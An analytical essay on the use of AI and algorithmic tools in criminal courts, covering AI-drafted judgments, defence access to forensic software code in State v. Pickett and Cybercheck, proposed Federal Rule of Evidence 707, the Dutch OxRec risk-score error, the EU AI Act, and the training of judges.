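The timing of a draft judgment can be stronger evidence of prejudgment than its wording. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a Colombian trial for sexual offences against a child. Before the trial had ended, the defence found in the digital file a draft judgment convicting the defendant and sentencing him to 18 years in prison. The draft assessed the testimony and showed signs of generative AI. The trial court said that someone had uploaded it by mistake and that it was not final. Colombia's Supreme Court held that the draft raised reasonable doubts about the judge's impartiality and gave the case to another judge, but it did not annul the proceedings up to that point.

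Some deference is visible only across many cases. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, release rates dropped sharply at the score where the algorithm's recommendation changed to detention, whatever reasons the judges gave. An appeal court reviewing one ruling at a time cannot detect this pattern, but a court system can if it keeps both scores and decisions.

### Whether support tools are safer

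Many court policies accept AI as long as it only supports a judge who makes the final decision. Some legal scholars argue that this can be worse than openly delegating the decision to the AI. People who monitor a machine that is usually right tend to become less alert, and may lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. Officials may also accept a less reliable tool because they expect the judge to catch its errors. If the judge misses them, the defendant's case is decided by a tool that officials would not have trusted to decide alone.

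A support tool that drafts a ruling can also take over part of the reasoning, because writing the ruling might have shown the judge that the conclusion was wrong. Suppose a judge is inclined to admit a gun as evidence but cannot convincingly explain in writing why the search was lawful. That difficulty is a sign that the search may have been unlawful. If the tool writes the explanation, the judge may never notice the problem.

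Human clerks have long written summaries and drafts for judges, so an AI tool doing the same is not a reason to ban all assistance. A judge can ask a clerk what they left out and why they found an argument persuasive, although a busy judge may not. American judges often override risk scores, so support does not always turn into delegation. But a draft supplies the reasons, which a judge given only a score still has to write.

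The scholars who make this argument suggest giving AI separate tasks that do not require a judge, rather than a share in the judging. Transcribing a hearing is a good example, because the parties can check the transcript against the recording. Part IV of the Chubut ruling, by contrast, decided whether the court could use the main evidence against the defendant, and the judge had not read the chatbot's text closely enough to delete its opening line.

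## The right to challenge an opaque tool

Contestability is a party's practical ability to challenge an AI tool's output and its use in the case. A formal right to object is not enough, because a lawyer can do little to challenge a number that nobody will explain. A party also has to know that the output exists, and the defence in the Chubut case might never have known without the chatbot's leftover line. Prosecutors need contestability too, because a faulty tool can clear a guilty defendant.

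### What the defence needs

A defence lawyer may need up to six things, and each exposes different mistakes.

| The defence needs | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that someone used a tool | That there is an output to challenge | Whether the output is right |
| The inputs | Wrong or missing facts, such as a closed charge listed as pending | Whether the tool weighs correct facts properly |
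| Validation studies | How well the tool worked, on whom, and who ran the tests | How it works on people or samples unlike those in the tests, or after an update |
| Error rates | How often the tool makes each kind of mistake | Whether this output is one of the mistakes |
| Access for an expert | Whether the result changes when the expert reruns the tool or alters an input | Why it changes, if the expert cannot see the method |
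| Source code, the instructions programmers wrote | Bugs, hidden steps and departures from the published method | Whether the published method is sound |

Few cases need all six. The PSA's point values are public, so the robbery defendant's lawyer can find the mistaken pending charge with only the score report and the court file. The DNA result from the gun is harder to challenge because its input is a laboratory signal that the lawyer needs an expert to read. A generative assistant's inputs include the documents and instructions someone gave it, and the court may not have kept them.

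Source code is most useful when programmers wrote the tool's rules. It is less useful for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learned from data, and an expert would learn more by testing a working copy.

### Ruling on disclosure and on admissibility

A judge who hears a challenge at trial must decide separately what the other side has to disclose and whether the result is admissible before the jury. The judge should usually rule on disclosure first, because the defence cannot properly attack the reliability of a method it has not seen.

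To have material about a tool disclosed, the defence usually has to show why it needs the material, but the best proof would be an error that only the material could reveal. Instead of requiring that proof, a judge can ask the defence expert what could be wrong with the tool and how the material would help to find it.

The test for admissibility varies by court. Rule 702 requires a federal judge to decide whether the method is reliable. Some state courts use the older Frye test, from a 1923 case, which requires the method to be generally accepted in its scientific field. Neither test requires the method to be perfect, and if the result is admitted, the defence can still try to persuade the jury to give it little weight.

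At bail and sentencing hearings, where most evidence rules do not apply, the judge may not have to rule on whether a tool's output is admissible. The remaining questions are what must be disclosed about the tool and how much weight its output should get. In *Loomis*, the court allowed judges to consider a score even though the tool's developer kept the calculation secret.

### State v. Pickett

Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett and another man of firing into a group in Jersey City in 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett took as he fled. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the samples from the gun were unsuitable for it. The state sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver.

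The trial judge held a Frye hearing, at which the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code and development records, but the judge refused. The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

Perlin argued that the code was a trade secret in a competitive market, where at least ten other groups had developed similar software. He also argued that the defence did not need it, because the company had published its method, let people test the program online and could point to more than thirty validation studies. He estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

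The company did offer an inspection, on strict terms. A defence expert could look at the code on the company's computer, under video surveillance, and take notes by hand. Any breach would bring an automatic penalty of $1 million. The state later dropped some of the conditions, but kept the penalty and the requirement to take notes by hand.

The appeal judges accepted that the code was a trade secret. But they held that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, and that a court can do this without hiding the code from a defendant. It can issue a protective order that allows the expert to use the material only for the case, and punish leaks. Courts routinely do this when companies sue each other over software. The judges also used Perlin's estimate as a reason against the offer. They reasoned that if reading the code takes eight years, an expert taking notes by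 hand cannot review it properly and needs to run it.

Under the ruling, a defendant must show a "particularized need" to obtain disclosure. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company and anything unusual about the case. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had filed a 24-page declaration explaining what he would look for. In an earlier case about ballistics software, the same court had overturned a disclosure order because the defence had offered nothing so concrete.

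The ruling gave the defence access but left the trial judge to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable enough for the jury. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors asked the appeal court to reconsider, arguing that the court had relied on incorrect information.

### Whether tests can replace the code

Eighteen courts had already refused to order a review of TrueAllele's code, mostly because validation studies seemed enough. The Appellate Division looked at who had done the studies. Only seven of the 36 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None of the 36 checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The advocacy group Upturn added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study.

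The earlier rulings were also not fully independent of one another, because many relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, *Commonwealth v. Foley*. That decision cited two studies without mentioning Perlin's part in them. The New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

New York City's DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, is the best evidence that code review finds errors that tests miss. The program had passed validation and been used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered disclosure, reviewers found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without telling the user, which tended to overstate the evidence against the defendant. The city stopped using it. Garrett and Rudin add that a New York judge later suggested reviewing convictions that had relied on the program.

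The court's other main example, a rival program called STRmix, is weaker. The court attributed false results in sixty cases to a coding error, but its footnote quotes a news report that the original and corrected figures appeared to be the same. The court also accepted that testing, not code review, had first revealed the errors. STRmix (2021) published a correction of what it considered false statements in the briefs. In a brief in a later case, New Jersey prosecutors accused one of the defence's computer scientists of misusing a newspaper article to make the errors sound catastrophic.

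The judges also argued that tests cannot fully validate this kind of software. An analyst can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood sample, but no measurement gives the true value of a likelihood ratio, the number that DNA mixture software produces. The judges are right about the exact number, but a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often the software implicates someone who did not contribute. Such tests can show whether the software usually points to the right people. They are less able to show whether a ratio of one billion should have been one million, a difference that could matter to a jury.

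Code review and testing therefore find different errors. A court that can get both under a protective order has little reason to choose between them, especially since the state conceded in *Pickett* that disclosure would not harm its case. Other courts still disagree. In 2022 New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield*, reasoning that evidence of its reliability reduced concerns about secrecy and the developer's role in the studies.

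### Cybercheck

Cybercheck, a program that purportedly uses public online data to place people at crime scenes, was used in murder trials with much less support than TrueAllele, which had a published method and dozens of studies. In one trial, prosecutors had no direct evidence tying a defendant named Black to the scene. According to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*, Cybercheck's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the program had located Black's phone a few feet from the scene, and put its accuracy above 90%. Jurors said afterwards that their guilty verdict had depended on this evidence.

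In April 2024, lawyers for two other defendants, both charged with murder in Akron, Ohio, demanded the tool's code and algorithm. According to a news report reposted by Smith Forensic (2024), they also alleged that Mosher had lied under oath about his expertise and made false claims about where the technology had been used. Mosher did not answer the reporters' questions, and his company declined to comment because of the court proceedings.

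A New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence because nobody had established that it was reliable or accepted, and an Ohio judge blocked it when Mosher would not disclose the method, according to The Law Reporters' *Legal Challenges Mount Against AI Software Used in Thousands of Criminal Cases*. WIRED's investigation, which the AI Incident Database excerpts, found that Cybercheck had supplied evidence in prominent cases that was either demonstrably wrong or impossible to verify by other means. Ohio prosecutors eventually decided not to use Cybercheck's reports in several murder cases.

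A tool can also do harm before any judge rules on it. New York state police used Cybercheck evidence to make an arrest in the Megan McDonald murder case, but the special prosecutor told News 12 that she had "not relied" on it. An arrested person can lose a job or a home even if the evidence behind the arrest never reaches a jury.

The two histories suggest that, before turning to the source code, a judge should ask who has tested the tool, where its accuracy figure comes from, and which courts have accepted it. These questions would have exposed much of the trouble with Cybercheck. If a vendor cannot answer them, the judge can exclude the result without ordering anyone to read code. If the answers are good, as they partly were for TrueAllele, the code becomes worth arguing about.

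### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover AI outputs offered without an expert. It is aimed at witnesses who only operate the tool, like the face recognition operator described earlier. It would not have applied to Perlin's testimony in *Pickett* or Mosher's in the Cybercheck cases, because both men testified as experts, and in state courts.

The first version would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" and exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments", according to Law360. The May 2026 redraft, which added the expert and notice requirements, covers "artificial intelligence" instead. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in place of an expert.

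The draft note from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would be useful to judges even if the rule never takes effect. It suggests that they consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer, and the opposing party, have access to the system;
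- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why the process works.

If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. That party can still establish reliability by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that the system makes few errors. This approach is more permissive than a ban on black-box evidence, and it fits the view that good tests can justify trust in a process nobody can follow.

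The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties already offer AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI outputs often work like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Without the rule, a party might avoid that standard by offering AI output without an expert.

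Critics objected to the proposed rule for different reasons. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, presumably because a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might seem to encourage parties to do without one. In testimony collected in the *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), the committee was urged to write standards for machines instead of making every judge adapt rules meant for human experts.

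The redundancy argument holds for cases like *Pickett*, in which an expert testifies. It is less convincing when a witness only operates the tool, because the committee found that Rule 702 does not clearly apply there. The redraft also addresses part of the concern about unreliable evidence, because it normally requires an expert.

In the abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, Bellin proposes another way to close the gap, which is to count statements by AI as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them out of court. Under Bellin's proposal, an officer also could not repeat a chatbot's conclusion unless an exception applied. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules fit AI, since their usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with software. Bellin answers that courts can also use the hearsay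 framework to separate statements worth admitting from those that are not.

By the end of 2026, none of this had become federal law. In May, the committee put off action while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). It planned an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). By November, officials seemed close to shelving the project, and Law360 reported concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. The committee that supervises federal rulemaking next meets on 5 January 2027 (PRIA, 2026, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). Until a rule exists, federal judges must apply the general rules to a witness who only operates the tool.

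### What replaces cross-examination in a capital case

Courts have long relied on cross-examination to expose weak predictions, even in death penalty cases. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered the death sentence of Thomas Barefoot, who had murdered a police officer in Texas. At his trial, the jury had to decide whether he would probably commit more violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would, and one put the chance at "one hundred percent". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that about two out of three long-term predictions of this kind were wrong.

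The majority upheld the sentence, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. The majority reasoned that such psychiatric predictions were not always wrong, and that the defence could cross-examine the psychiatrists, call its own and let the jury decide whom to believe. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought jurors would give a doctor's opinion so much weight that cross-examination could not correct for it.

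Suppose prosecutors in the robbery case offer a software prediction of future violence instead. Barefoot's lawyer could ask the psychiatrists why they had not met him and how their past predictions had turned out. Nobody can question a program under oath, and the technician who ran it may not know the answers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests that the opposing party could challenge an output with reports, data and its own expert, or by showing that the system has produced contradictory outputs. It also suggests telling jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. Similar general warnings barely changed people's decisions in the experiments described earlier, so this instruction is a poor substitute for the other methods.

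However, an expert with a working copy of the program can test it in ways that a lawyer cannot test a psychiatrist. The expert can correct the pending charge and see how far the prediction falls, or change only the defendant's race or neighbourhood and see whether the prediction changes. A psychiatrist cannot forget the first answer and reassess the same man with one fact changed. The expert can also run the program on hundreds of past prisoners whose outcomes are known.

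Software may therefore be easier to challenge than a human witness, but only for a defendant who has the program, the inputs and someone able to test them. Many defendants cannot afford an expert. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court required states to provide a psychiatrist for poor defendants when prosecutors use psychiatric evidence of future dangerousness at a capital sentencing. By the same reasoning, a state that offers a software prediction should pay for someone who can test it. The argument in *Barefoot* fails if the defence has no access to the software, because it depends on the defence being able to expose a bad prediction.

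Rule 707 would probably not help at sentencing, where most federal evidence rules do not apply. A judge who wants the defence to have a real chance to challenge the prediction would need to order disclosure and funding directly.

### Why public acceptance is no test of scrutiny

Courts may feel less pressure to provide any of this if the public is satisfied that a human makes the final decision. People tend to regard a machine's decisions as less fair than a judge's. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether human review removes this difference. The 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

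Even minimal human review eliminated the overall gap. It closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, so some distrust remained despite the overall result. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate.

The finding shows that people's approval of human review depends little on how careful the review is. Suppose one judge spends twenty minutes checking the inputs behind a bail recommendation and another signs it after ten seconds. If the public considers both procedures equally fair, a court cannot use public approval to tell which judge checked the inputs. Public confidence could remain high even if the judges' orders repeated every error the tool made. The finding does not show that human review is worthless, or that the public is wrong to want it.

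The defendant has more reason than the public to look closely at a tool's output, but may also assume that a judge's signature means somebody checked it. A court that wants to know whether its judges scrutinise outputs has to examine their work, as in the tests for automation bias described earlier.

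## Who answers for the decision

A judge who signs a detention order is legally responsible for it. An appeal court can overturn the order, and the public may blame the judge if it turns out badly. But a judge has effective control over an error only if they could have detected it and changed the decision. In the robbery case, the judge has that control because the court file shows that the supposedly pending charge is closed. The judge lacks it over some other errors but is still responsible for the order.

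### A Dutch risk score with swapped formulas

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. In 2018 it began using a risk score called OxRec, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026). In February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported that the software contained swapped formulas and had never predicted reoffending accurately. The Inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations gave the wrong risk, according to Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*. The service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, which suggests roughly 11,000 wrong assessments each year. The tool often rated the risk too low, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), so some of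 these errors may have endangered the public.

Suppose a Dutch judge read one of the faulty reports and released a man it rated low risk. The judge was free to reject the advice, but checking the man's age and record against the file would not have revealed the fault, because those facts were correct and the error was in the calculation. A judge who read 200 such reports a year might have seen 50 wrong assessments that all looked plausible. Someone with access to the software could have found the fault by working through a few cases by hand, and someone with thousands of old cases could have compared the ratings with later convictions. The judge could do neither, but still had to answer for the release.

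### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is meant to give people real control over such tools. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. An assistant that drafts rulings would count, but software that only removes names from judgments would not. The high-risk list also includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act defines these authorities to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, which probably covers a probation service.

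Some tools may escape these duties. A listed system that does not profile people is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The vendor makes this assessment itself and must document it. A company could describe software that summarises evidence as preparatory, even though its summaries can affect a ruling. A simple points table may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The Dutch Inspectorate concluded that OxRec meets that definition, according to the law journal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*.

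Four provisions matter most to judges.

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Developers must design a high-risk tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it | From 2 December 2027 |
| Choice of overseers (Article 26) | The court or agency using a high-risk tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | From 2 December 2027 |
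| AI literacy (Article 4) | Developers and organisations using any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Right to explanation (Article 86) | The court or agency must explain, to a person whom a decision seriously affects, the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

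The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86 or the list of high-risk uses. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older tools comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. A tool like OxRec could therefore remain in use for years before the Act's oversight rules apply to it.

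The amendments also weakened the AI literacy duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires only that they take measures to support AI literacy, and adds that nobody has to guarantee a particular level for any individual. A court could comply by offering training that leaves some judges unable to interpret a risk score. From December 2027, Article 26 will require more of anyone who oversees a high-risk tool.

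It is unclear whether a defendant can already use the right to explanation. The postponement does not cover Article 86, but the right covers only high-risk tools, and the rules that classify tools as high-risk do not yet apply. The right is also limited in content, since a defendant could learn that an OxRec rating had influenced the decision without learning that the formulas were wrong.

Article 14 has a similar weakness. It requires tools to be designed so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but general warnings about a tool's limits barely changed people's decisions in the experiments described earlier. When a probation service runs the tool, the person assigned to oversee it will probably be a probation officer, and the judge who relies on that officer's report may have no oversight role under the Act.

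### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, criticised rules of this kind before the Act became law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
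2. This protects the public only if the person can recognise and correct bad outputs.
3. Research suggests that people mostly cannot. They accept wrong advice and reject good advice.
4. The policies therefore make flawed tools seem safe, and they shift blame from the agencies and vendors that chose the tools to the front-line users.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than let machines decide alone. Green would also let the public review this justification before the agency adopts the tool.

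The best reply to the third premise is that oversight takes more than one ability. A judge may be bad at guessing when a score is wrong but good at noticing when the case file contradicts it. The unusual bail decisions that researchers checked in Harris County, for example, all reflected errors or gaps in the data. No agency can check every future defendant's data for such problems in advance, so they would remain if the judge's review were removed.

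Later evidence mostly supports Green on whether people can improve on a tool's advice, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic city chose their overrides no better than chance. This evidence doesn't refute the reply, because the bail studies measured overrides in general, not whether judges catch errors visible in the file. Oversight rules therefore seem justified for mistakes a judge can see, but they seem to offer weak protection against a fault like OxRec's.

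Margaret Satterthwaite, an independent expert who reports to the United Nations as Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, gives another reason for doubt in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025). She points out that a judge cannot easily check an opaque tool for flawed data, and that repeating the tool's work by hand would use up the time it was supposed to save.

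There is less evidence on who is to blame. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2026) relayed the probation service's position that its algorithms are not decisive and serve as a kind of mirror for professional judgment. Reclassering Nederland's *Netherlands probation service* likewise states that the decision always rests with the professional. Both statements may be true, but neither explains how the wrong formulas stayed in use from 2018 until the service paused OxRec in February 2026.

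Judges can also shift blame to the tool. Albright suggests that some follow lenient recommendations to protect themselves from criticism. The agency can then say the judge was free to disagree, while the judge can blame the agency's tool, and neither has to explain why nobody checked it.

### The Council on Criminal Justice's framework

Most of the checking can happen before a tool reaches a courtroom. In March 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, published *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, a voluntary framework for agencies considering an AI tool. A task force chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, produced the framework, which has five phases, each ending with a checkpoint.

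In the first phase, the agency defines a specific, measurable problem and explains why AI would solve it better than the alternatives. If too many defendants miss court, for example, text-message reminders might help more than a risk score. The agency also assesses whether it has the data, staff and legal advice to run the tool responsibly. If it cannot explain why AI is preferable, or has serious gaps and no plan to fill them, it should pause.

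In the second phase, classification, a team that includes legal experts and end users first screens for six prohibited uses. These include deciding on someone's liberty without the possibility of substantial human review and impairing a person's right to contest a decision. A secret risk score might be prohibited for impairing that right unless the vendor agreed to disclose more. The team then examines how opaque the tool is and how it would change current practice, and rates its risk and its opportunity (potential benefit) as low or substantial.

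| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Implement carefully, with enhanced safeguards | Generally avoid |
| Low risk | Deploy with standard safeguards | Compare costs and benefits first |

Almost any tool that influences bail, sentencing or parole will count as a substantial risk, so the choice depends on whether there is good evidence of a benefit. Under the framework, teams should distrust promised improvements that lack independent evidence, and compare the tool with the best alternative use of the same money. Since the Dane County trial has so far found no detectable benefit, a team there would probably have to classify the PSA as a tool to avoid, even though it is one of the most transparent.

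The third phase is the contract. For a high-stakes tool, the agency should require independent validation, audit rights for outside experts, notice of every change and retesting after updates. The vendor should also accept liability for the system's errors and compensate the agency if the tool causes civil rights violations. These terms partly address Green's worry about blame, because they make the company pay for errors that a judge could not have caught. They could also spare defendants a dispute over access like the one in *Pickett*. If the vendor refuses the required terms, the agency should find another vendor or reconsider using AI.

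The fourth phase, implementation, begins with a pilot of at least six months for a substantial-risk tool. The agency compares the results with its existing practice and formally decides whether to continue. It trains users to recognise automation bias, tells the public about the tool and preserves people's ability to challenge decisions the tool influenced.

In this phase, users must record a reason each time they override the tool's output, but the framework does not require one each time they accept it. This safeguard could backfire because it makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. Satterthwaite cites UNESCO's concern that judges may end up explaining why they departed from a system's result instead of why they reached their own. Requiring a short reason in both cases would remove the imbalance.

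The fifth phase is continued monitoring. An agency should fully reassess a substantial-risk tool every year and whenever the software changes significantly, the agency uses it on a new population, or problems appear. For simple tools, the recommended checks include verifying calculations, which could have revealed OxRec's swapped formulas. An agency that already uses a tool should go through the same assessment and ask whether it would approve the tool today.

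The framework's steps seem sensible, but there is little evidence so far of how well they work. Small counties may lack the staff to follow them, and the task force leaves open whether states or professional bodies should share the work. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts 2026) introduces three case studies of hypothetical uses that the task force published in September 2026. They concern police reports, public defenders and prison classification, so none deals with a tool for judges.

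The five phases also do little about a judge who uses a public chatbot, because no purchase triggers a review. The framework recommends a policy for these tools that sets out which tasks staff may use AI for, what information they may enter, and how they must review and record its use. Such a policy could forbid what the Chubut judge seems to have done, but it depends on judges following it without supervision.

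### Judicial control and the right to a human judge

The framework leaves final approval of a high-stakes tool to the head of the agency or someone with similar authority. Satterthwaite argues that judges themselves must decide whether to adopt any technology that might affect their decisions. Otherwise a government or company could influence rulings through the design of a tool without giving a judge an order. In China, she reports, AI tools monitor judges' decisions and encourage judges to conform to the model's outputs. In Poland, software that allocates cases gave one judge 56 in a single draw while others received few or none, and a Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice to consider the system.

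This is a strong argument about who should have a veto, but judges should not settle every question about a tool. They may have no more technical expertise than other officials, and a court with a large backlog has its own reasons to adopt a tool that saves time. An elected legislature also has a better claim to decide how many people to detain to prevent one violent crime, since that is partly a political question. A reasonable division would let the legislature set limits on how courts may use predictions, independent experts test the tool, and the judiciary refuse any tool that fails the tests or threatens judicial independence.

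Controlling the courts' own purchases would also not be enough. The Dutch probation service chose OxRec, and judges received the tool's results in the service's advice. To protect judges from a fault like OxRec's, the judiciary would need a say over the tools that other agencies use to advise it.

Satterthwaite also holds that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires a human judge. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions, but they gave different reasons. Some thought only a human could show the understanding a family case requires, or respect a defendant's dignity when deciding guilt. Others said AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned decisions. This last argument is the weakest, since language models can now write competent legal arguments and may improve further. Better AI would not refute the argument from dignity,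 because it does not depend on what AI can do, but people who care mainly about accurate verdicts may not accept it.

A right to a human judge also guarantees less than it may seem to. The Dutch defendants all had human judges. The right can protect people from a faulty tool only if the judge can find the fault or has good reason to believe someone else has looked for it.

Satterthwaite's recommendation that predictive analytics should "never be used as a basis for prosecution or detention" goes much further. If it rules out any use of a risk score in a decision to detain, it conflicts with bail practice across the United States and would leave bail judges to make the same predictions unaided, which the New York research suggests many do badly. A narrower reading, which rules out only detention based solely on a score, would be as hard to enforce as the rule in *Loomis*.

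### What an institution can settle in advance

An institution has the records and experts to answer questions whose answers are the same in every case, but a judge has to answer those that depend on the person in court.

| Subject | What an institution can settle for all cases | What only the judge in the case can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the tool is right locally, and for which groups | Whether this defendant differs from the people tested in a way that affects the risk |
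| Errors | Whether the software calculates correctly | Whether the facts entered about this defendant are right |
| Missing information | Which kinds of facts the tool ignores | Whether one of those facts matters here |
| Permitted use | Which decisions the tool may inform | Whether the law and the evidence justify this order, or a milder one would be enough |
| Challenge | What the vendor must disclose, and who pays for an expert | Whether this party has had a real chance to contest the output |

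If the institution has met its responsibilities, the judge can detect most of the remaining errors, and so is largely responsible for what he or she can control. If it has not, the judge cannot make up for this by reading the file more carefully, and should give the tool's output little or no weight.

Parties should still be able to challenge a tool after it has been approved. If a defence expert had found OxRec's swapped formulas in one case, the judge could have disregarded the score in that case, but the same fault would have remained in thousands of other reports. Judges therefore need a way to report faults to someone with the power to suspend the tool and have earlier cases reviewed.

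## What judges are taught, and whether training works

Even if an institution has tested a tool properly, the judge has to notice when a charge listed as pending is closed, or when the defendant differs from the people in the tests. Many countries now have courses for judges. A large randomised trial in Pakistan found that training changed how judges used an AI assistant, but it did not test whether they became better at catching such problems.

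### How many judges have had training

In a UNESCO (2024) survey of judicial operators, 44% used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI training. The survey covered more than 500 people in 96 countries, according to IGF's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024). The figures include lawyers and prosecutors as well as judges, and they are out of date because the survey ran from 2023 to April 2024.

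In late 2025, researchers contacted a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22% used one daily or weekly. More than 45% had received no AI training from court administration, according to PYMNTS. With so few replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

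Judges who use AI in their private lives are more likely to use it at work, according to the full survey report, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Some may therefore be learning how to use it at work from their private use. But errors can be harder to notice at work. A judge may never find out that a summary left out a fact, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday soon finds out if the hotel does not exist.

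In June 2026 the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that required AI training for judicial officers either, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*.

### What the courses and guides cover

A judge who receives an AI output in a case about liberty needs at least four skills: using error rates to work out how often such an output is wrong, spotting when the tool is a poor fit for the case, resisting the urge to defer to the tool, and writing reasons that would justify the order to someone who had never seen the output.

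UNESCO published its AI guidelines for courts in December 2025. They contain 15 principles, and UNESCO has trained more than 36,000 judicial operators in 160 countries, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. In a draft released for consultation in 2024, UNESCO advised judges not to rely entirely on AI for any decision on the merits of a case. It also advised them to use language models to find material they could assess themselves, but not to use them to research matters they could not assess.

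This last rule is useful for a judge using a generative assistant, who can open a cited case and read it. It would be too strict for risk scores, because no judge can independently confirm that a defendant has a 33% chance of reoffending. Judges who applied it would have to ignore nearly all scores, including the well-tested ones.

In April 2026 UNESCO and the University of Oxford opened a free online course for judges and other legal professionals. It has six modules and takes about 18 hours, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI*, but the launch text in SUFE's *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI* (2026) gives 12 hours plus optional material. Up to 100,000 people in 100 countries can take it, according to Exeter College (2026). Ignacio Cofone, one of its academic directors, says it teaches no coding and concentrates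 on decisions judges have to make, such as how much to rely on a decision support tool. Participants work through scenarios involving risk assessments, drafting tools and AI-generated evidence, and receive a checklist for examining AI systems.

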